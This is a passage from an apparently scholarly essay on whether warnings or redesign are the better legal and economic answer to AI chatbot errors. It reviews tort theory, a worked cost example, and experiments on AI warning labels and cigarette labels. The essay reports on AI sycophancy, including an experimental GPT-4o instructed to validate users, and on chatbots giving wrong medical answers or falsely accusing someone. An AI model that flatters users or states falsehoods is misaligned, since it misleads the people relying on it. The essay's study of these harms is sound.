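The drafters of the 1998 rule cited legal scholar Howard Latin's 1994 article, *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*. Latin argued that comment j assumes a "Rational Risk Calculator", a consumer who reads the warning, understands it correctly and chooses accordingly. He proposed a "Mistake and Momentary Inattention" model instead.

Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, separate his reasons for thinking that people never read a warning from his reasons for thinking that they read it and still make mistakes. Some people don't read warnings because they can't read well, are children, leave such matters to their doctor, or face so many warnings that they stop looking.

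People who do read a warning can still misjudge the risk, and Hanson and Kysar review the psychological reasons. People tend to think they are less vulnerable to a given risk than others are. They also overestimate their own control. In one experiment, subjects believed that practice would make them better at predicting coin tosses. A regular chatbot user could similarly come to believe that he is good at spotting bad answers. And once people have chosen a product, they tend to ignore information that casts doubt on the choice. Hanson and Kysar think these biases are a more lasting problem than ignorance, because people mostly cannot unlearn them.

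Other scholars, whom Hanson and Kysar call the "Over-Estimators", believe that consumers exaggerate the dangers of products and avoid some that they would be better off using. If this is true of chatbots, sterner warnings and heavier liability could both do harm. Part of Latin's argument would still hold, because it is also about attention. The worker on the garbage truck slipped even though he may have known exactly what the compactor could do to him.

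Latin doubted that courts could reliably judge whether a warning works. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, finds this too pessimistic and argues that properly instructed juries can do so. Software developers can test whether a notice works by showing it to half their users and comparing the two groups.

### When a warning is the better choice

Latin accepted warnings as a supplement to a reasonably safe design, and for some risks nothing better exists. The Texas dissenters quoted a California court, which observed in a case about a household cleaner that a power saw would look absurdly dangerous to jurors who had to ignore its instructions. So would garden pesticides and microwave ovens. If the law disregarded warnings, manufacturers would have to withdraw many useful products that are safe when people use them as directed.

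Some redesigns would destroy a chatbot's value in the same way, for instance by making it answer only when it was certain.

Users' needs also differ. Geistfeld gives the example of a gas grill that works well on a patio but could explode in an apartment if it leaked. A redesign might add nothing for people with patios, while a one-sentence warning on the box can alert everyone else not to buy it. Design-defect law ordinarily leaves buyers to decide whether a product is worth its remaining risk, and they need information to do that. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) also counts access to cheaper but less safe products among the interests that may sometimes outweigh safety.

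This defence is weaker for software than for grills. A grill works the same way on a patio as in an apartment, but a chatbot can respond differently to different requests. A novelist wants it to invent things while a patient does not, and the model can usually distinguish the two by their questions. Anthropic already sells one model with two levels of safeguards. So a developer that cites its users' varied needs as a defence should first explain why the product can't adapt to them.

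The Texas dissenters also argued from fairness. If a manufacturer has to compensate people who ignored its warnings, it will raise its prices, and careful customers will end up subsidising careless ones. That complaint is reasonable when someone leans over a tyre despite a warning, but it has less force when even careful customers can't tell which AI answers need checking.

Moore and Lewis also note that people pay less attention to useful warnings because so many others state the obvious. A developer that adds a caution to every answer may therefore make users less likely to notice the few that matter.

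### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

When comparing a warning with a redesign, economists ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that it should bear the cost of the accident. A party that bears this cost has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

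Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, points out that if people were fully rational and knew every risk, they would always choose an efficient level of safety and need neither warnings nor liability. Geistfeld shows how this fails when buyers know less. Suppose a product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1,000 of damage, which averages $10 per buyer, and a $5 safety feature would remove the risk. Buyers who don't know about the risk will prefer the version that is $5 cheaper, so a manufacturer that doesn't have to pay for injuries can profit by leaving the feature out and by not disclosing the risk.

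Courts often apply the Hand test, named after the judge Learned Hand, to such cases. Under this test, a party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. In Geistfeld's example, the precaution costs $5 and the expected loss is 1/100 × $1,000, or $10, so omitting the precaution is negligent.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that a court should ask only which party was in the better position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party would pay, and the court would not have to make the comparison itself. This test is attractive for AI because a judge may have no way of telling whether a different training method would have prevented an error, and the developer is far more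 likely to know.

The developer is almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider for a hidden fault in a model. Suppose a chatbot is unreliable about one class of blood pressure drug. If a million users each asked it one question about medicines and then spent ten minutes checking the answer with a pharmacist by phone, the calls would take about 167,000 hours in total, mostly to confirm correct answers. The developer could look for the fault once, using a list of drugs and a few days of testing.

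The case for a safer design is weaker when the misuse is obvious. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to invent a drug chart for a training exercise and later gives the invented doses to a real patient. She could easily have avoided this by remembering that the doses were invented. The developer could have prevented it only by making the chatbot refuse to write training materials, which would inconvenience every nurse who uses them sensibly.

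Many cases fall between these two. People ask chatbots for medical advice even though Google, for example, tells them not to rely on it, and developers can see that people ask. A user who relies on such an answer makes a predictable mistake, which the developer may be able to prevent more cheaply than the user can. Calabresi himself doubted that people could judge their own chances of disaster, because disaster always seems to happen to "the other guy".

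### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has one million users, and each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm that would cost $200,000. The developer should expect 100 users to be harmed, at a total cost of $20 million.

The developer adds a warning. Half of the users notice it, 80% of those understand it, and 25% of those who understand it act on it. Multiplying the three gives the share of harm that the warning prevents:

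0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10

The warning therefore prevents $2 million of harm and leaves $18 million. For $5 million, the developer could also redesign the model to prevent 70% of the remaining harm, or $12.6 million. The table treats the warning as free.

| Measures | People harmed | Cost of harm | Cost of harm plus redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Warning only | 90 | $18 million | $18 million |
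| Redesign only | 30 | $6 million | $11 million |
| Both | 27 | $5.4 million | $10.4 million |

A better warning would leave less for the redesign to do. If w is the share of harm that the warning prevents, the redesign is worth its cost as long as

0.7 × $20 million × (1 − w) > $5 million

The redesign remains worthwhile until w, the share of harm the warning prevents, reaches about 64%, more than six times its value here. More persuasive wording alone could not raise it that far. Even if everyone who understood the warning obeyed it, it would prevent only 40% of the harm, because the other users never noticed it or didn't understand it. To pass 64%, the developer would need, for example, 90% of users to notice the warning, 90% of those to understand it and 80% of those to act on it.

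The table omits two costs. One is the time users spend acting on the warning. If each of the 100,000 users who act on it spends $20 worth of time checking, the total is $2 million, which cancels the whole benefit. A developer could easily overlook this cost because its users bear it.

The redesign may also make the chatbot less useful, a loss not included in its $5 million price. After that price, the redesign has a net benefit of $7.6 million, or $7.60 per user. If it made the chatbot refuse so many harmless questions that the average user lost more than $7.60 worth of help, the developer would do better to keep the warning and drop the redesign. Anyone defending warnings on economic grounds should try to show such a loss.

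The developer pays the $5 million for the redesign, while the $12.6 million in avoided losses benefits people who would otherwise have been hurt. For the developer, the redesign is only an expense unless the law, its customers or its conscience makes it count those people's losses.

### What the sum leaves out

If the redesign cost $13 million instead, it would fail the test by $400,000, and a well-informed user might agree beforehand that paying $13 to avoid an average of $12.60 in harm was a bad bargain. But without the redesign, 63 people would each suffer a $200,000 injury, and each could ask why everyone else's $13 mattered more. Under Scanlon's theory, we compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up their losses. This might favour the redesign, depending on whether we consider the risk beforehand or the harm afterwards.

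The figure of $200,000 also depends on an unstated moral choice. If the developer values injuries by lost earnings, an injury to a poor person counts for less than the same injury to a rich one, and a product whose users are mostly poor will seem to need less protection.

The sum also leaves out who gets hurt. The users who notice, understand and obey a warning are probably those best able to look after themselves, while children and people reading in a second language are more likely to miss, misunderstand or disregard it. Harm to someone who ignored a clear warning also counts the same as harm to someone who never had a chance to see one, such as the builder whom the chatbot accused of fraud.

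A calculation like this can undervalue warnings too. If the developer made the $5 million redesign but told nobody about the remaining risk, the total would rise only from $10.4 million to $11 million. But the 30 people hurt could fairly complain that the developer knew about the danger and didn't tell them.

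## Experiments on warnings attached to AI systems

In the worked example, half of users notice a warning and a quarter of those who understand it act on it. Those figures were invented, but experiments can measure similar quantities.

A user who reads a warning still has to do several things to avoid a mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI systems that may be wrong. It distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision).

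One of these can happen without the others. The man who asked about his blood pressure tablets might have doubted the answer and taken the cold remedy anyway. He might have looked it up and found a web page with the same mistake. Or he might have rejected the answer because he distrusted chatbots in general, without ever learning whether it was right. In one experiment in the review, Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged what 77 people did. Those who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it.

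Nearly all of the 18 studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. So when a warning fails, the experiment usually can't show at which step it failed, and the developer's remedy depends on the step. A bolder notice may help users who never doubt the answers, and a link to a good source may help those who have doubts but find checking laborious. If users check and still miss the error, the developer has to correct the answer.

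### A label on a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects people from sycophancy. They recruited adults who had been in a real dispute, for instance over excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

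One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic label said "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that this behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The analysis covered 2,610 people.

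The table shows each label's effect size (d) compared with no label. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.2 is usually called small. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
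| Trust in its performance | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief of being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

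The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, and that they would call a label ineffective only if its interval excluded an improvement of that size. Of the four intervals for the two explicit labels on the last two outcomes, only the one for the impact label's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets this standard. So the experiment did not establish a benefit, but a small one remains possible.

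The impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

Still, any benefit was small. The effect was −0.09, so the average person who saw the impact label was about as sure of being right as someone at the 46th percentile of the group without a label.

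Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither explicit label reduced that feeling. A woman who has told a chatbot about an argument with her sister can accept that chatbots flatter people and still believe her sister should apologise. She may also think that flattery works mainly on other people.

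The experiment had no group that talked to a less flattering chatbot, so it can't show what share of the chatbot's influence remained despite the labels, or compare a label with a redesign. Earlier experiments, some by the same researchers, found that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a relationship than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. This is indirect evidence for changing the model, which Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend.

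They cite a similar result from *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

### Laws that require a chatbot to say it is AI

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the weakest of these labels. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also remind users known to be minors at least every three hours. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires AI companions to give a similar notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

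Some of the rules are closer to mitigation than to disclosure, since they don't depend on a teenager heeding a banner. SB 243 also requires operators to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Another New York proposal, Senate Bill S9051B, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

The basic label in the sycophancy experiment closely resembles the notice these laws require. The label had no effect, but the participants had signed up for a study with a chatbot, so they probably already knew they were talking to a machine. The result therefore doesn't show that the laws fail at their most obvious purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person.

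Another experiment, by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, avoids this problem because the researchers told participants that a response came either from a human or from an AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, knowing the source was an AI did not protect people from its influence on their judgements and intentions. So a law of this kind may well keep users from being deceived about what they are talking to, but there is little reason to expect it to make bad advice less persuasive.

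### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Experiments have also found little benefit from general warnings about errors, although they are less conclusive than some of their titles suggest. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. One of the two groups saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback.

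The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. This interval is too wide to conclude that warnings fail, since the data are about as consistent with the notice halving the odds of switching as with it doubling them.

The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight. They averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues point out that a warning has little room to lower trust that is already so low. It might have more effect on people who believe most of what ChatGPT tells them.

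The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment tested whether the notice made students less likely to follow ChatGPT, not whether it helped them catch errors. Among the students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. This is weak evidence that the notice prompted some thought, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

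Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice on a misleading text. For their first experiment, the researchers used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everybody. Most of the 603 American adults in the experiment read this article, and the rest read a harmless one about a radio host.

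People who saw ChatGPT's notice after the misleading article agreed with the article's claims about as much as those who saw no notice. The result was about 5.8 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one, which statisticians call moderate evidence of no effect. This is more informative than a nonsignificant result alone. Other readers first saw a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes state falsehoods. The passage lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them.

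Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers knew too little about economics to find the flaws. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the passage made them sceptical but left them unable to verify what they read, and the man with the tablets would have had the same problem.

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general notice. The researchers recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be wrong.

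A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw the advice with the words the model was least certain about highlighted in red and pink. A fourth group saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved what Bo and colleagues call appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. They measure it by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice:

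- Without the disclaimer, people who disagreed with the advice at first went on to follow it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.2.
- With the disclaimer they followed it 71% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.6.

This is what a warning should do, because people who rejected good and bad advice equally often would only be exchanging one kind of mistake for another. The highlighting and the missing answers came closer to that exchange on the logic questions, where they made people better at rejecting wrong advice but seemed to make them less willing to accept right advice.

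The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak, though. It did not significantly improve appropriate reliance in the bean-jar task or the overall accuracy of answers to the logic questions. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference in the ratio at least this large would arise by chance 4% of the time, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be expected to look significant even if none of the aids worked.

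Bo and colleagues also asked their participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify the advice only by rethinking the problem themselves. That may be enough for a logic puzzle, but it would not have been enough for a factual question about medicines, a kind of question the researchers avoided.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) gives weak evidence for the plausible idea that disclaimers can backfire by making a chatbot seem honest. One respondent reported feeling more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study had 52 respondents, mostly highly educated men, who rated short paragraphs of advice and how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them. The disclaimer's position and prominence made no statistically significant difference. But respondents rated its influence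 at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, close to the 3.40 they gave when it was in bold type, so these ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do.

### A warning that did change minds

The strongest evidence in favour of warnings comes from experiments on political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combines two experiments that measured people's attitudes or beliefs before and after a conversation with an AI. Some participants got a short warning designed to improve their understanding of AI. The warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and a general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

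This is far better than the 10% assumed in the worked example. It also rules out the simple conclusion that people ignore whatever they read about AI. (It would still fall short of the 64% that would make the redesign in that example a waste of money, if one can compare persuasion with injury at all.)

The warnings had no significant effect on people's overall trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. This is the reverse of the sycophancy experiment, where labels lowered trust but barely changed behaviour. So a developer can't find out whether a notice protects users by asking how much they trust the product, because trust can change without behaviour changing, and vice versa.

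One possible reason a warning would work against persuasion but not against sycophancy is that people who expect an argument can prepare to resist it. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, and people have less reason to resist a conclusion they already wanted to reach. The content of the warning may also matter, since people learn much less from a banner of one or two sentences than from a lesson on how AI persuades.

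Teaching doesn't always work either. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Knowing that an AI system may try to influence them could help users resist a political argument even if they can't judge all its facts. It helps less with a wrong answer to a factual question, where users have to know or find the right one.

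A warning can make people less easily persuaded without making them more accurate. Someone who discounts a sound argument because of a warning is worse off, like someone who ignores correct medical advice. Experiments on persuasion would need to vary the quality of the arguments to measure this harm.

### Cues that help people check

Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. They found more promise in cues that make checking easier or identify the answers that need checking.

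The second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, with another 620 people, tested a specific correction. Most participants read a new article on trickle-down economics with made-up experts and statistics. Some then saw a 77-word note saying that fact-checkers had found parts of the article misleading and outlining the main criticisms of the theory. The note significantly reduced the article's influence, with an effect size of 0.36. A general passage about the flaws of AI, shown alone, had an effect size of 0.25, which was not significant. The difference between the two effects wasn't significant either. When people saw both, the article had no detectable influence.

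A developer can rarely attach such a note, because if it knew which answer was wrong, it could correct the answer instead. Showing sources is more practical. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question, and the researchers made half of its answers wrong. They also varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

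| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones. When there was also an explanation, as there usually is in a chatbot's reply, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about 6 points.

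Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even those who clicked were usually wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. This fits the distinction Blanchard and colleagues make between trying to verify an answer and succeeding.

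People also agreed with fewer of Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%, against 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them. A developer that can detect a contradiction might do better to have the model try again before showing the user anything.

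Another option is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving human-AI collaboration with descriptions of AI behavior*, gave people such descriptions for AI systems in three fields. According to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors better and rely on the systems more appropriately. If the man with the tablets had read that the chatbot was unreliable on blood pressure drugs, he would have known to ask a pharmacist.

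Developers could write these descriptions from their own test results. Anthropic's finding about closed-book questions would be much more useful beside an answer to such a question than in a system card. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people treat riskier and safer topics in the same experiment, so nobody has shown that users become more careful when a topic is known to be error-prone.

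Sources and descriptions of failures are still not mitigation in the strict sense, because they work only if the user makes an effort. Even long training leaves a good deal of risk. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version of ChatGPT included deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version did not. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped. But a one-line notice is unlikely to protect a patient from errors that mislead trained doctors.

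### Habituation, rare harms and vulnerable users

Most of these experiments took minutes, while many people use chatbots every day for years. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is repeatedly unnecessary. They expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users, and suggest showing a disclaimer only when an error is especially likely.

Short experiments can't measure whether users learn to ignore a warning they see repeatedly, and the high error rates in these experiments add to the problem. In the experiments by Kim and Bo and their colleagues, about half of the advice was wrong, so readers would often have been right to take a warning seriously. If a real chatbot is wrong once in fifty answers, a notice below every answer is a false alarm 49 times out of 50. As the model improves, users will have even less reason to look at the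 notice, and the remaining errors may catch them off guard.

Participants are also paid to be attentive, and Spearing and colleagues kept each page on the screen for a minimum time. If a notice doesn't work on people who have just been made to read it, it probably won't work on someone who has scrolled past it hundreds of times. Habituation therefore gives more reason to doubt the positive results, including the 48% reduction in persuasion, than the negative ones.

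Online studies could also underestimate the effect of warnings. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents and were told not to look anything up. Someone about to swallow a tablet has much more reason to check an AI's answer, and can ring a pharmacist.

Researchers can't ethically expose people to severe harm to see whether a warning prevents it. Spearing and colleagues chose economics as their topic partly to avoid spreading false claims about health. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to let people skip sensitive topics, and told participants afterwards that its flattery had been part of the experiment. So the evidence concerns quarrels, quizzes and opinions, and applying it to an overdose or a suicide takes some guesswork.

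Rare harms are also hard to measure in experiments. The harm in the worked example affects 1 user in 10,000, so an experiment with 2,610 people would be expected to produce about 0.26 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved this risk, researchers would need roughly 470,000 people in each group. Hardly anyone except large developers has access to that many users.

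These studies included few of the people whom warnings are most likely to fail. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited adults, most of them aged 25 to 44, although several laws on companion chatbots focus especially on minors. Bo and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers with a record of completing online tasks well. None of the experiments on warnings set out to study people in a mental health crisis or people who depended on a chatbot for company. The sycophancy labels did not reduce the feeling of being understood. That feeling may be much stronger in someone who talks to the same chatbot every night, so a label may protect them even less, but no one has tested this.

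Developers could fill some of these gaps without putting anyone at extra risk. They could compare how often new and long-time users open a source after seeing the notice, or test a more specific notice over several months. They could also look separately at results for users whose conversations suggest they are young or distressed, provided they protected those users' privacy.

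## Warnings and mandated disclosure in other fields

Makers of cigarettes and household chemicals have printed warnings for decades, so researchers have had far longer to study those warnings than AI warnings. Other fields also offer evidence on how disclosing a fault changes the disclosing firm, which the chatbot experiments did not measure.

### How well product warnings work

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 results from 66 articles. It expresses them as correlations (r), where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would mean it fully determined the outcome. The table separates labels that ask people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes, from labels that explain how to use a product safely.

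| Effect of the label on | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels explaining safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

A drinker can notice, understand and remember a warning label and still want the drink. Instructions for safe use are easier to follow because they don't require people to give up the product. Someone who reads that an oven cleaner gives off harmful fumes can open a window and still clean the oven.

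The two figures for behaviour convert to effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.37 and 0.85. The labels on the sycophantic chatbot had effects of at most 0.09 on people's belief that they were in the right and on their willingness to make amends. Part of this gap may not be real, because journals are more likely to publish studies in which a warning worked.

These results are only partly encouraging for AI developers. "Check important information" is also an instruction for safe use, but checking an AI's answer is slower and less effective than opening a window to clear fumes. As the experiment with Theta showed, it often fails.

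The meta-analysis also gives some reason to worry less about habituation, since labels were slightly more effective when people saw them more often (r = 0.12). They were much more effective when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for them (r = 0.49), but notices in chat windows usually appear without such a campaign.

### Pictures on cigarette packs

Cigarettes provide the best evidence on what a warning does over weeks of use. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-week randomized trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their cigarettes each week, and staff put warning labels on the packs. One group got a text warning on the side of the pack, as American law already required. The other got a text warning with a picture of the harm, covering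 the top half of the front and back.

Among smokers who saw picture warnings, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those who saw text warnings alone (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The pictures worked about equally well for smokers with little education or low incomes, so the benefit did not go mainly to the people best able to look after themselves.

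An odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.14, just below the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues chose as the smallest effect worth having from a chatbot label. For cigarettes, a small effect is well worth having, because a picture costs almost nothing to print and may prevent deaths. The trial also compared a better warning with a worse one, so it doesn't measure the effect of a warning compared with no warning.

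Smokers who saw the pictures did not rate their chance of harm higher than the others did. They felt more fear and disgust, thought more about the harms of smoking and talked more about quitting. Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis, *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs*. The pictures seem to have changed feelings rather than beliefs, as in Voorhoeve's example of the smoker. If so, repeating that chatbots make mistakes will probably achieve little, because users already believe it.

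The trial warrants caution because the smokers reported their own attempts to quit, knew that the study was about labels, and earned up to $200 for taking part. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer trial with 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months the smokers bought cigarettes through the study in their usual packs, in blank packs, or in packs with Australian pictures of harms such as a gangrenous foot.

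The pictures made these smokers think about quitting more often, but daily consumption fell by about two cigarettes in every group. After three months, 5.5% of the picture group had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. The odds ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 3.79, so the trial was far too small to rule out the benefit that Brewer and colleagues found. Both results may also be correct if pictures help only smokers who are already thinking of stopping.

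E-cigarette warnings don't seem to backfire by pushing vapers back to cigarettes. According to UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, researchers did not find this effect in a meta-analysis that tested for it.

### Terms that hardly anyone opens

Smokers handle a packet with a warning on it many times a day, whereas users have to click a link to see terms of use. Some economists have defended unread contracts with the "informed minority" hypothesis, which holds that if a few careful buyers read the terms and buy elsewhere when they are bad, competition should force sellers to treat everyone decently.

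In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. At that rate, one or two thousand of every million people signing up for a chatbot would open the terms, and far fewer would reach the clause on liability. So few readers are unlikely to put enough pressure on companies to improve their terms.

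Comparing products online takes so little effort that Bakos and colleagues argue shoppers skip the terms because they are hard to read and understand, not because they are hard to find. A more prominent link would therefore make little difference.

Terms that people don't read give them no warning, but can still discourage them from making a claim later. In four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that clauses people had not read when they signed had a significant psychological effect on them once they discovered a deception. The man with the tablets might look up the "sole risk" clause after he leaves hospital and decide, perhaps wrongly, that he has no case.

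*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers be allowed to enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they put it in a warning box with a standard border designed by the government. Because people's attention is limited, sellers would have to leave out of the box anything customers already expect and list the rest in order of importance to customers. For a chatbot, the $100 cap on liability would probably qualify for the box, but "can make mistakes" probably would not, because everyone expects it.

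### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think findings like these are reason to reject mandated disclosure altogether. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good" in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name.

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) attributes that failure to the politics of passing disclosure laws, the incentives of the firms that carry them out, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. By requiring a disclosure, a legislator can appear to have dealt with a problem at little public expense. The firm then has an incentive to write something that satisfies the rule without alarming anyone. The customer gets similar documents from her bank, her landlord and her doctor, and couldn't keep up with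 them all even if she could understand each one.

A disclosure law can do harm by taking the place of a better one. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems need meaningful regulation and then work out what kind would help.

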